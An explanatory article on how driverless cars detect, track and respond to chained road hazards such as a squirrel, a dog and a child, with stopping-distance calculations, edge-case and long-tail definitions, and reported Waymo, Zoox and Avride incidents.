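# How driverless cars handle unusual sequences of road hazards

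## The squirrel, the dog and the child: what the car has to do

In a driverless car, software does all of the driving and nobody sits ready to take the wheel. Several companies run such cars as taxis in American cities. Most of what the cars encounter on a trip is ordinary, such as a braking van, a pedestrian at a crossing or a dog in the road, and their developers have prepared for it many times over. Combinations are harder to prepare for, because familiar hazards can appear in an order or at a spacing that nobody has recorded or tested, and the car's response to the first hazard changes how much road it has left for the next.

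Suppose a driverless car is travelling along a residential street at 25 mph when a squirrel runs out from between two parked cars, followed by a dog and then a child. This is a hazard sequence, which is two or more hazards that reach the car's path one after another, close enough together for one to affect how the car handles the next.

A very similar sequence has happened on a real street. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) describes a video from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Visibility is very poor and parked vehicles block part of the view. A couple of small dogs chase a ball into the street, a couple of children chase the dogs, and the robotaxi brakes suddenly for the first dog. The video is evidence that a driverless car can handle such a sequence, but Waymo chose the clip and posted it on its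 own X feed, so it can't be used to estimate how often driverless cars succeed.

Waymo operates driverless cars in 15 American markets and reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* gives the fleet size in its title. Motional, Tesla and Zoox are also expanding.

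### The system and its limits

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that does all the driving without counting on a human driver to step in. Much of what carmakers have sold as self-driving does not qualify, because it relies on a human driver. Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* described Tesla's Full Self-Driving as automating some of the steering and braking but still requiring a person with hands on the wheel. That made it driver assistance, so its failures are only indirect evidence about an ADS.

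SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and Waymo describes its own system as Level 4. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which paraphrases the standard in its preliminary account of a crash, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Level 4 system handles every part of driving without human intervention, but only in restricted areas or conditions. If something fails, the system must bring the car to a safe stop on its own.

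The restricted conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which an ADS is designed to operate. In California the ODD is partly a legal matter. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) records that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger ODD for the company on 21 November 2025. A year later the department reduced it by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, after three of them entered a construction zone and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega, in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), reported that Waymo then suspended its commercial freeway rides in every market but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

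However, an ODD describes places and conditions, not events. A quiet street in clear weather is well within a robotaxi's ODD whether or not a squirrel, a dog and a child are about to cross it. So the ADS is responsible for handling the sequence, even if nothing like it appeared in training.

When an ADS cannot or should not continue a trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. For example, it might pull over to the kerb after a sensor fails. Braking for the child is different because its purpose is to avoid a collision, and the car may well drive on afterwards. A person may then give the car advice or decisions from a distance, which is called remote assistance. In the crash that the NTSB describes, a remote agent in Michigan phoned the emergency services and later directed the car, two thousand miles away in California, to the kerb.

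In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who writes on autonomous vehicle safety, calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" of unusual situations and adds that the industry needs to get serious about how well it works. Remote assistance could help if the dog lay down in the road and the software found no acceptable way past. But if a child appears 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph, the car has to respond by itself, because it covers that distance in about 1.1 seconds, which is too soon for remote assistance to help.

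### From the sensors to the brakes

The squirrel is the smallest of the three and probably the hardest to sense. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) describes the three main kinds of sensor on Waymo's cars. Lidar measures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings by timing the return of laser pulses. Cameras supply colour and enough detail to read a street sign or tell a red light from a green one. Radar measures velocity and works through the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. The cars carry all three partly because each sensor has gaps that the others can fill. Cameras measure distance poorly, for instance, and radar is too coarse to distinguish an old tyre from a living animal. The car also stores a detailed map of the street, so the onboard computer can devote its processing to whatever is moving or new.

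The next step is detection, in which the software picks out the readings that belong to one object, works out where the object is, and estimates what it is. These are separate tasks, and an accident described in Popular Science shows why the distinction matters. A Tesla in driver-assist mode appeared to drive into a deer without braking. Sayan Mitra, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, suggested that there was too little contrast for the camera to pick out a grey deer against a grey road. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco pointed out that the car also lacked a precise measurement of the deer's distance and speed. With lidar, software that fails to recognise an animal may still register something solid, of a certain height, moving into the lane, which is often enough reason to slow down.

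Identifying the object still helps. A driverless car that stopped for every small branch would make little progress, and braking hard for a squirrel risks a rear-end crash. The software therefore has to weigh the importance of avoiding the object against the delay and danger of doing so. A developer could reasonably build a system that barely reacts to a squirrel, and this may be the right decision when the squirrel is considered on its own.

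By the time the dog appears, the software should have a track for the squirrel, which is a running record of one object's position, speed, type and history. The dog needs its own track, and the software needs at least two position readings to estimate its speed from the change between them. (Radar can measure the speed of approach directly, but a dog crossing from the side is moving mostly across the beam.) If the sensors refresh ten times a second and the dog runs at 5 m/s, it moves half a metre between readings. That is easily enough to measure, but the software has to wait a tenth of a second for the second reading.

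The software forecasts where each object it is tracking could be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. The dog may carry on across the road, stop in the lane or double back. A human driver may also take the dog as a sign that somebody is running after it, which is a forecast about a person the software is not yet tracking.

The car's planning software uses the forecasts to choose a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point along it. A typical planner compares many possible trajectories on collision risk, legality, comfort and progress. It repeats the comparison many times a second, so it can revise a decision to slow down for the dog. On Waymo's cars, separate software checks the chosen trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

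Then the child comes out from between the parked cars, and the car has to repeat every stage for a new object, with much less road to spare. An arm or a shoulder appears first, then enough of the child for the software to start tracking. The planner drops its previous trajectory and commands full braking, and the brakes take a little time to build up force. Together, these steps make up the system delay, during which the car continues at its old speed. At 25 mph, it travels 1.1 m every tenth of a second. "Milliseconds really matter", Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said of objects that appear from behind a parked car, in an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

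### Separate modules and end-to-end training

The software has to do the work described in the stages above, but developers disagree about how to divide it up.

In the older, modular design, engineers write or train a separate component for each job, such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars or planning the car's movements. Each component passes a fixed record to the next, and a programmer has decided in advance what the record contains. For a vehicle, it might hold the type, the speed and whether a turn signal is on. The main advantage is that engineers can trace faults. If the car hit the dog, the logs show whether the detector missed the animal or the planner had the right information and produced a bad plan. The weakness is that later components never receive anything the programmer left out of the record. If the record for a dog has no place for the angle of its head or the way it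 is chasing something, the planner cannot use those clues, even if the cameras recorded them clearly.

In an end-to-end design, a neural network learns the whole path from sensor data to driving. Training passes errors in the final driving output back through the network and adjusts every part of it, so the network learns what information about a dog is worth keeping. Wayve, a British company, set out from the start to train one network for the entire task. Tesla switched to this approach after dropping its older code. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the modular version had been much easier to debug, but said his team found it very hard to write human values into rules.

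A driving system can be both modular and end-to-end. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, and that engineers can train a system with several modules this way, as Waymo now does. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three components. The first quickly fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned numerical descriptions of them. The second is a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. It supplies broader judgements about odd scenes. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire, where the lane beside it may be physically clear but the model can signal that the car should take another route or turn round. The third component uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and generate the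 car's trajectory.

Waymo says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space, so the fast component has to deal with the child. The slower vision-language component could help only if the chase had been in view for long enough before the child appeared, and then only by providing a hint to slow down because something odd is happening. Waymo has not claimed that its system would infer this from the chase.

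Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end system, which turns pixels directly into steering commands, is a black box that nobody can properly validate. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but the engineering point seems sound. If the software produces an explicit list of objects, an engineer can check whether and when the child was on it. Understanding AI suggests that both camps exaggerate the contrast, noting that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" and that the company has written about training an "Emergency Reflex". Supporters of end-to-end training reply that it copes better with unfamiliar scenes. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that it gives a vehicle more of the reasoning it needs to handle them. That is plausible, but he was stating an expectation and gave no measurements. With either design, the car still needs enough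 road to stop.

### How much road the car needs

A stopping distance has two parts. The car first travels at its old speed for the length of the delay, then it brakes. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

If the child is at a distance *D* that is shorter than this, the car hits the child at a speed of

√(*v*² − 2*a*(*D* − *vt*))

provided that braking has begun before it gets there. If it has not, the car arrives at full speed.

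If a child emerges 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) and the system delay is 0.5 seconds, the car covers 5.6 m before it starts to brake. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs another 8.9 m to stop, or 14.5 m in all, so it hits the child at about 13 mph. The table gives the same calculation for cars that responded differently to the two animals, and for human drivers with a delay of 1.5 seconds.

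| Response to the squirrel and the dog | Speed when the child emerges | Distance to the child | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ignores both | 25 mph | 12 m | 14.5 m | Hits at about 13 mph |
| Car slows and stays slow | 10 mph | 12 m | 3.7 m | Stops with 8 m to spare |
| Car slows, then speeds up again | 20 mph | 12 m | 10.2 m | Stops with under 2 m to spare |
| Car slows, then speeds up again | 20 mph | 8 m | 10.2 m | Hits at about 12 mph |
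| Human driver does not slow | 25 mph | 12 m | 25.7 m | Hits at 25 mph |
| Human driver slows and stays slow | 10 mph | 12 m | 8.1 m | Stops with 4 m to spare |

The person in the last row, who had slowed for the dog, stops in time despite having three times the car's delay. The car hits the child because it had not slowed. Speed when the child appears matters more here than anything that happens afterwards, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

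An earlier hazard can make the next one easier to handle. The squirrel and the dog give the car a reason to slow down before the child is visible, and doing so solves most of the problem. A car that ignores them is no better prepared for the child than it would be on an empty street. A car that slows and then returns to 20 mph keeps a small part of the benefit, enough to stop within 12 m but not within 8 m. On these assumptions, a car can stop within 8 m only from about 17 mph or less. This doesn't settle how long the car should stay slow once the dog has gone and the empty road looks like a good reason to speed up.

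The table understates the advantage of slowing in one respect, because most of its rows put the child 12 m ahead even though a car that has slowed will also have covered less ground. Braking moderately, at 3 m/s², from 25 mph to 10 mph takes about 2.2 seconds and leaves the car some 7.5 m further back than if it had stayed at 25 mph. If the faster car would be 12 m from the child, the slower one would be about 19 m away.

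The outcome also depends on having those 2.2 seconds. If the child is only one second behind the dog, a car that began to slow gently for the dog is still going about 18 mph. Even a car going 10 mph hits a child who steps out 3 m ahead, at roughly 7 mph.

The assumed braking of 7 m/s², about seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity, requires a dry road and decent tyres. The assumed half-second delay is a round number, not a measurement of any particular car, and the result for the car that ignored the animals is quite sensitive to it. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, that car would hit the child at only about 4 mph, and below roughly 0.28 seconds it would stop in time. With a delay of 0.7 seconds, it would hit the child at about 18 mph. The assumed values matter little for the car that had slowed to 10 mph, which would stop in under 6 m even if the road allowed braking at only 3 m/s².

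A real crash allows a partial check on the gap between the car and the human driver. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB puts the Waymo's speed before braking at 17 mph. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

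If both had braked at 7 m/s², those figures imply that the car began to brake about 0.3 seconds before the modelled driver would have. The table assumes that the human brakes a full second after the car, so its human driver is much slower than Waymo's attentive one. If the driver in the example has a delay of 0.8 seconds, the impact speed at 12 m falls from 25 mph to about 20 mph, which is still higher than the car's 13 mph. This check tests only the difference in delay, and it relies on impact speeds that both come from Waymo.

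The comparison also leaves out the choice of speed. Waymo's paper on its human reference model, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, explains that the modelled driver inherits whatever the car was doing before the conflict began, so the model measures only the last-second response. When the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (2026), opened an investigation, it noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. On the same assumption about braking, a car moving at just under 6 mph needed about another half a metre to stop. An approach at 16 mph would very nearly have avoided contact, so the speed before the girl appeared is at least as important a question as the reaction to her.

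These calculations all assume that the car brakes in a straight line. Swerving while braking lengthens the braking distance, because tyres have a limited amount of grip to share between steering and braking. If the road allows at most 7 m/s² and the car uses 4 m/s² of it to turn, about 5.7 m/s² remains for braking, and the braking distance from 25 mph grows by around 2 m. A chase adds another difficulty, because the squirrel, the dog and the child are all running the same way, so a car that steers ahead of the dog moves towards the space that the dog, and then the child, will occupy next.

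Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a June 2026 crash report from San Francisco in which a dog came out between two parked cars on the right of a northbound Waymo. The car began to slow and moved left, but the dog kept crossing in the same direction and they collided. It is hard to tell whether braking in a straight line would have spared the dog. The report lists the car's speed as 16 mph. At that speed, a car needs about 7 m to stop on the assumptions used here, and a dog that emerges between parked cars can easily be closer than that.

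## What makes a situation an edge case

If a squirrel, a dog and then a child appear in front of a driverless car, its speed when the child appears depends on how its software responded to the animals. That response depends largely on the data developers used to train the software and the situations in which they tested it. People in the industry tend to call anything outside that training and testing an edge case. But the term has several meanings, and part of the disagreement over how driverless cars handle strange events comes from people using it differently.

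### Edge cases, corner cases and unfamiliar data

For safety, the most important definition of an edge case is a situation that a system's training and testing covered thinly or missed altogether, whether or not people find it rare. Koopman argues for a similar definition. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, such as builders in yellow vests. They are a common sight, but the system's training had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones.

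*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey of the research, defines an edge case as a situation with one condition at an extreme, such as very poor visibility. It defines a corner case as several ordinary conditions at once, such as moderate rain on a curved road in dense traffic when somebody brakes suddenly. Many researchers treat the two terms as synonyms, according to another review, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). The squirrel, the dog and the child make a corner case in the 2024 survey's sense, because each is ordinary. They are also an edge case if the training and the tests included nothing like the chase.

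"Out-of-distribution" is a statistical term for data unlike the data a system learned from. In Koopman's example, the training data form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. A road that is still damp after the rain has stopped lies between them, and software with no data from damp roads may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, so the software has nothing to extrapolate from. The damp road may be more deceptive, because software that treats it as dry will plan for a shorter stop than the car can make.

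An edge case can consist entirely of familiar things. Koopman gives the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a portable stop sign, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but a system can be trained on thousands of each without learning that the correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

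The chase is even harder to notice because it is a combination spread over time. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) separates new objects in familiar-looking scenes from familiar objects in changed conditions, but the chase involves neither new objects nor changed conditions. Every camera image shows an ordinary animal or child on an ordinary street, so software that checks images one at a time for unfamiliar content would find nothing wrong. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks corner cases by how complex they are to detect, and puts those that appear only over a series of images at the top.

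None of these terms means "difficult". *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case may be easy even if the developers never saw it. A dog in a Halloween costume, for example, is probably easy. The paper also points out that some cases stay hard however much the system is trained, such as a pedestrian who is mostly hidden. A child behind a parked SUV is a common example.

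### The arithmetic of the long tail

The long tail, or heavy tail, is a very large number of rare situations whose combined risk is too large to ignore. Unlike with the damp-road problem, developers may have collected data in all the right conditions and still have missed some of these situations. Koopman compares this to estimating lottery payouts from a million purchased tickets, a large and unbiased sample that almost certainly contains no grand prize.

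In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) worked out how this affects road testing. Suppose a car runs into an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every kind of surprise they find. They will see about 1,000 surprises. How much safer the fixes make the car depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

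A car that meets a surprise about once every million miles will meet about 1,000 of them in a billion-mile test. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each turns up about once every 100 million miles, or ten times during the test, and the developers will almost certainly find them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turns up about once every 100 billion miles, so nearly all of the 1,000 surprises are different, and the developers find only about 1% of the kinds. Fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

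More generally, if one kind of surprise turns up every *m* miles on average, the share of kinds that developers have seen after *M* miles is

1 − e^(−*M*/*m*)

which gives the distances in the last row of the table.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between appearances of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
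| Share of kinds found in a billion miles | Practically all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left | 1.01 million |
| Test miles needed to halve the rate of surprises | 69 million | 69 billion |

Before the fixes, the two cars have the same crash rate, but the developers could tell them apart by counting how many surprises are of a kind they have already seen. With 100 kinds of surprise, about 900 of the 1,000 are repeats. With 100,000 kinds, only about five are.

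Koopman was illustrating a possibility, not reporting a measurement, and one of his slides has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". On real roads, some surprises presumably recur every week and others never recur. The calculation also assumes that every fix works and removes only one kind of surprise. The first assumption is optimistic. Koopman has since cited reporting on a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, which are a common sight.

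A single fix may remove more than one kind of surprise. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it can't, because each rare problem differs in kind from the others and patching one leaves the rest alone. But a reply to the post mentions that human drivers have fallback rules such as "don't hit things", which work even when the driver has no reliable idea what the thing is. A rule like that could deal with thousands of kinds of surprise at once, so whether a driverless car has one that works matters much more than how many surprises its developers have fixed individually.

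### Coincident, linked and self-caused sequences

Hazard sequences arise in three ways. In a coincident sequence, unrelated hazards occur together by chance, as when a squirrel crosses the road and two seconds later somebody opens the door of a parked van. In a linked sequence, one hazard causes the next or both have the same cause, as when a dog chases a squirrel into the road. In a self-caused sequence, the car's own response creates the next hazard. For example, it brakes hard for the squirrel and is hit from behind, or it swerves around the dog into the path of a cyclist. All self-caused sequences are cascades, as are linked sequences in which one hazard causes the next.

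The same three participants can produce any of these kinds of sequence. If the child happens to be crossing when the animals run out, the sequence is coincident. If the child is running after the dog, it is linked. If the child was waiting on the pavement and ran out to fetch the dog because the car had stopped, the car helped to cause the sequence. A few seconds of camera footage might look much the same in all three cases.

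### The argument that sequences exceed what the car can do

The case for doubting driverless cars here is short:

1. Developers can vouch for a car only in situations close to those in which they trained and tested it.
2. Ordered combinations of ordinary hazards are too numerous for developers to cover.
3. So developers cannot vouch for the car in most hazard sequences.

Fifty types of hazard, such as a dog, a ball, an opening door and a cyclist running a red light, can form 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 ordered sequences of three different hazards. Timing matters too, as the stopping distances showed. If each of the two gaps between hazards can take any of ten values, from half a second to five seconds, the count rises to 11.8 million. Five approach speeds and four kinds of weather bring it to 235 million, even with the hazards in fixed positions on the road. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*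 (2022) identifies the combination of rare dangerous events and a very large number of variables as the root of the long-tail problem.

If both claims are true, developers lack grounds for confidence that the car will handle a given sequence. The car may still handle it perfectly well, so the conclusion does not mean that the child will be hit.

### How far ability extends beyond training

The best recent test of the claim about training is *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), from the University of Tübingen. *Fail2Drive* measures how much worse driving models perform when something in a familiar scene changes. It uses CARLA, a popular driving simulator in which researchers often train and test a model on the same scenarios. "What looks like strong benchmark performance may just be strong memorization", Geiger wrote in a post that Futurism quoted.

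The researchers built 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 m. One route in each pair is a standard CARLA route. The other has the same road and traffic with one deliberate change, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. Seven models that had learned to drive from data attempted every route three times. None of the 17 types of change had appeared in their training.

The seven models' average success rate fell from 63% on the familiar routes to 48% on the altered ones, a loss of 15 percentage points. The average relative drop was 22.8%. Nearly all of the altered routes could be completed, since a rule-based program that the researchers had extended to cover the new scenarios, and that had perfect information about the simulated world, succeeded on 95% of them.

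For the squirrel, the dog and the child, the average matters less than how the results varied with the response each change required. The researchers compared results for the four best models using a score that combines success with general driving quality. When the models had to slow or stop for something unfamiliar ahead, the score fell by only about 7%. It fell by 34% when they had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when they had to do something they had rarely or never done in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In novel situations, the models mostly kept following the lane.

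Braking for unfamiliar animals was among the behaviors that carried over best, but the results varied by animal. Two of the models detected deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat like a person's, more readily than pigs and crocodiles, so they may also have trouble with a squirrel. One model had lidar but still drove into large obstacles that were clearly visible in the lidar data, because the rest of its software never marked them as objects.

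In one of the new scenarios, which comes close to a hazard sequence, a pedestrian crosses while the car is steering round a construction site. Construction sites and crossing pedestrians are both standard in CARLA, but the models had never had to stop halfway round a site in training. The scenario belongs to the group in which scores fell furthest. This is probably the study's most direct evidence that a model that can handle two hazards separately may not handle them together.

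However, the researchers tested only research models in a simulator, not commercial robotaxis, and they do not claim that their results apply to real roads. The routes were also too short to include a chain of three hazards.

The best-known evidence on the other side is an encounter in Mountain View, California, when Waymo was still a Google project. Chris Urmson, who led the project, showed it in his TED talk *How a driverless car sees the road*: a woman in an electric wheelchair was chasing a duck in circles on the road. He said nothing in the state's driving handbook covers this, but the car was able to "slow down, and drive safely". At a conference in 2015, he added that he would never have come up with such a scenario, however long he had been given. Government Technology's *Google tests autonomous cars for weird situations on surface streets* reports his explanation that the car must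 be able to recognise that something is weird and wait for it to play out.

Other accounts of the encounter are less flattering or end differently. Johnson (2014), in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*, wrote that the car "stopped and refused to go farther", and that researchers had to take the wheel whenever a car got stuck in this way. WardsAuto reported that John Krafcik, who later ran the project, told an industry audience that the car had waited for the way to clear and then driven on by itself, with no code written for the situation. The accounts agree that the car did not hit anybody, but disagree about whether it could continue without human help, which matters for a taxi service.

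Google designed its cars to handle situations they had not been specifically programmed for. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, July 2015* (2015) says that teaching a car every possible situation is not feasible, and describes a car slowing down and giving room to a skateboarder towed by a dog, without special code. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) gives the general rule, which is to slow down when unsure what something is or what it will do, and to stop when in doubt.

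These are a developer's own success stories, so they can't establish how often the rule works, but they do show that the claim about training is too strong. A car can act correctly in a situation far from anything in its training if one simple action is right across a wide range of situations and the software falls back on it. The Tübingen models had no such dependable fallback, which may explain much of the difference.

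The fallback works only if the software notices that something is odd and has time to respond. Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that a car needs a way to detect surprises, and he has since warned that machine learning tends to be overconfident in just these situations. The duck and the wheelchair were circling in plain view, so the car could wait and see. A child who runs out close to the car leaves no time for that, so the car has to become cautious when the dog appears.

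### Which combinations change the correct action

In the count of 117,600 sequences, a cat followed by a ball is separate from a squirrel followed by a ball, although the two are nearly the same problem for the car. The more important number is how many combinations require an action that the car would not have taken by handling each hazard properly as it came.

Most coincidental sequences of hazards need no special attention. If a van door opens two seconds after a squirrel has crossed, the squirrel matters only because it may have changed the car's speed and position. A car that can handle an opening door from any reasonable speed and position can also handle one after a squirrel. If 50 hazards require only four responses (carry on, slow down and pass, stop and wait, pull aside), there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 patterns of response to three hazards. With ten possible values for each of the two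 gaps between hazards, there are 6,400 patterns, which developers can test, compared with 11.8 million sequences when each hazard is treated separately. Some sequences still need special attention, particularly when the gaps are so short that the car must respond to two hazards at once.

Coincident sequences are also very infrequent. One commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that a large number of possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". Suppose, for illustration, that a car travelling at 25 mph meets each of the 50 hazards at random once every 10,000 miles. A dog followed within five seconds by an unrelated child would then occur about once in 2.9 billion miles. All 117,600 ordered trios together, with gaps of up to five seconds, would occur about once in 7 billion miles.

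Real hazards are not independent. If one dog in every hundred that runs into the road has a child running after it, the car meets a dog and then a child once every million miles, nearly 3,000 times as often as if the two were unrelated. Hazards also cluster at certain places and times, such as near a school at the end of the day. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on driving simulation, notes that rare objects, road layouts, behaviours and weather often occur together.

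The correct action also changes when hazards are linked. A car can slow down for a lone dog, let it pass and speed up again, but it should stay slow if a child may be following the dog. Koopman describes once seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle. Neither on its own gave him a reason to avoid driving through the gap between them. He slowed down because something felt wrong, then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see. Driving between them would have caught the leash and dragged the dog, and perhaps its owner, down the road.

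In self-caused sequences, where the car's response to one hazard creates the next, the correct response depends on how it will affect other road users. Moving left to avoid a dog is a good response on an empty road, but not when there is a cyclist on the left. A car that always moves left would still pass a test that included only the dog.

So the claim about combinations holds for only a minority of the 117,600, but that minority causes most of the harm. Nobody seems to know how large it is. Koopman believes there are practically endless context-sensitive combinations, and he gives local examples, such as students who race across a busy road from their bus a few minutes before lectures start. His examples can't show how large the group is, but they suggest that a list of hazard types is a poor way to estimate it, because what matters in each example is why the people are there. Developers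 can generate and test combinations by computer, but they first have to include the connection between the dog and the child.

### The dispute over the label

Companies and regulators argue about the term "edge case" because it can be used as an excuse. The public may forgive a failure more easily if it happened in a freak situation. Koopman complains that public relations departments use the label this way. The argument between companies and regulators became official in July 2026.

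On the Fourth of July, Waymo's cars blocked intersections in San Francisco as a crowd of more than 100,000 tried to leave a fireworks show. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of them caught fire, according to Entrepreneur, which drew on the New York Times. Entrepreneur reported that Waymo calls such moments edge cases, but did not quote the company using the term.

Four days later, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless systems about a pattern of interference with police, firefighters and paramedics over the previous several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". He called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency",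 a safety-engineering term for a design that is inadequate even when every part works as intended.

Morrison used the term to mean something rare or extreme, and in that sense he is right, since fire engines are on city streets every day. On the definition by data, an emergency scene could still be an edge case for a particular car, but that would point to a flaw in the car's training and wouldn't excuse the company. Koopman would agree, and he goes further by arguing that any mistake a driverless car makes without an equipment fault is by definition an edge case. This seems to stretch the term too far, because calling a mistake an edge case would then explain nothing and would hide the difference between a situation that developers missed and one that they trained for without success.

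Emergency scenes also limit the rule that worked for the duck, which was to stop when unsure. Stopping is usually safe, but a car that stops in front of an ambulance creates another hazard.

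## Tracking and predicting several moving things at once

A driverless car can respond badly to a squirrel, a dog chasing it and a child, even when all three are in plain view. The software may miss the squirrel, confuse the dog with the child, or predict the dog's path without accounting for the squirrel. Each stage relies on the output of the one before, so an early error can lead the planner to choose a dangerous trajectory that would have been safe if the earlier output were correct.

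### Detecting small animals and deciding to brake

Lidar pulses leave the sensor at fixed angles and spread apart as they travel, so a distant squirrel may fall between them. If neighbouring pulses are an angle *θ* apart (in radians), both horizontally and vertically, an object of width *w* and height *h* at distance *R* returns roughly

*N* = *wh*/(*Rθ*)²

points in each scan. At twice the distance, it returns a quarter as many. The table assumes 0.2 degrees between pulses, which is a round figure and not any company's specification, and treats the animals and the child as solid rectangles.

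| | Points at 15 m | Points at 30 m | Points at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel (20 cm wide, 10 cm high) | 7 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |
| Dog (60 cm wide, 50 cm high) | 109 | 27 | 7 |
| Child (35 cm wide, 120 cm high) | 153 | 38 | 10 |

At 30 m, the squirrel produces only two lidar points, both within 10 cm of the road, and a leaf could produce the same two. Software often discards points very close to the road surface to avoid treating every bump as an obstacle, and it can discard the squirrel's points too. Cameras record much finer detail but need light and contrast.

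The detector gives each possible object a score, and developers choose how high the score must be before the car brakes. Suppose a car's sensors pick up ten animals in the road and 10,000 harmless things that look a little like animals, such as leaves, bags and reflections. With a strict threshold, the car brakes for six of the animals and 0.1% of the harmless things, which makes ten false alarms. With a looser threshold, it brakes for nine of the animals but also for 1% of the harmless things, which raises the number of false alarms to 100.

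Needless stops can injure people. Test drivers at Zoox described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Other sudden stops happened because an internal problem shut down the whole driving system. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the reported injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven in testing.

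The software can reduce false alarms by waiting until an object has appeared in several scans. At ten scans a second, waiting for three in a row instead of acting on the first adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels 2.2 m. It is often better for the car to slow gently when the software is unsure about an object and brake hard only when it is confident. Passengers will barely notice the gentle slowing if the object turns out to be a bag, and if it is the dog, the car is already slowing before the child comes out.

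Developers have been answering questions about animals for more than a decade. In *Top 5 questions about self driving cars in Austin* (2015), Waymo, then still a Google project, assured people in Texas that its car could detect deer at the roadside even at night, distinguish them from objects such as mailboxes, and slow or stop if a deer seemed to be moving into the road. Deer are much larger than most of the animals that have since caused trouble.

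On 31 March 2026, also in Austin, an Avride test car killed a duck near Mueller Lake Park. The duck had been nesting in a planter outside an Italian restaurant, according to Guessing Headlights' *An Autonomous Vehicle Killed a Beloved Duck in Austin*. Lewis Pierce, the resident who reported the collision, wrote that the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all" (Landymore, 2026, *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*). Avride confirmed it was investigating a "wildlife collision" and paused testing on the roads around the lake, according to Axios' *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller* (2026). The company denied Pierce's claim that the car had run a stop sign, and said that a safety driver was behind the wheel.

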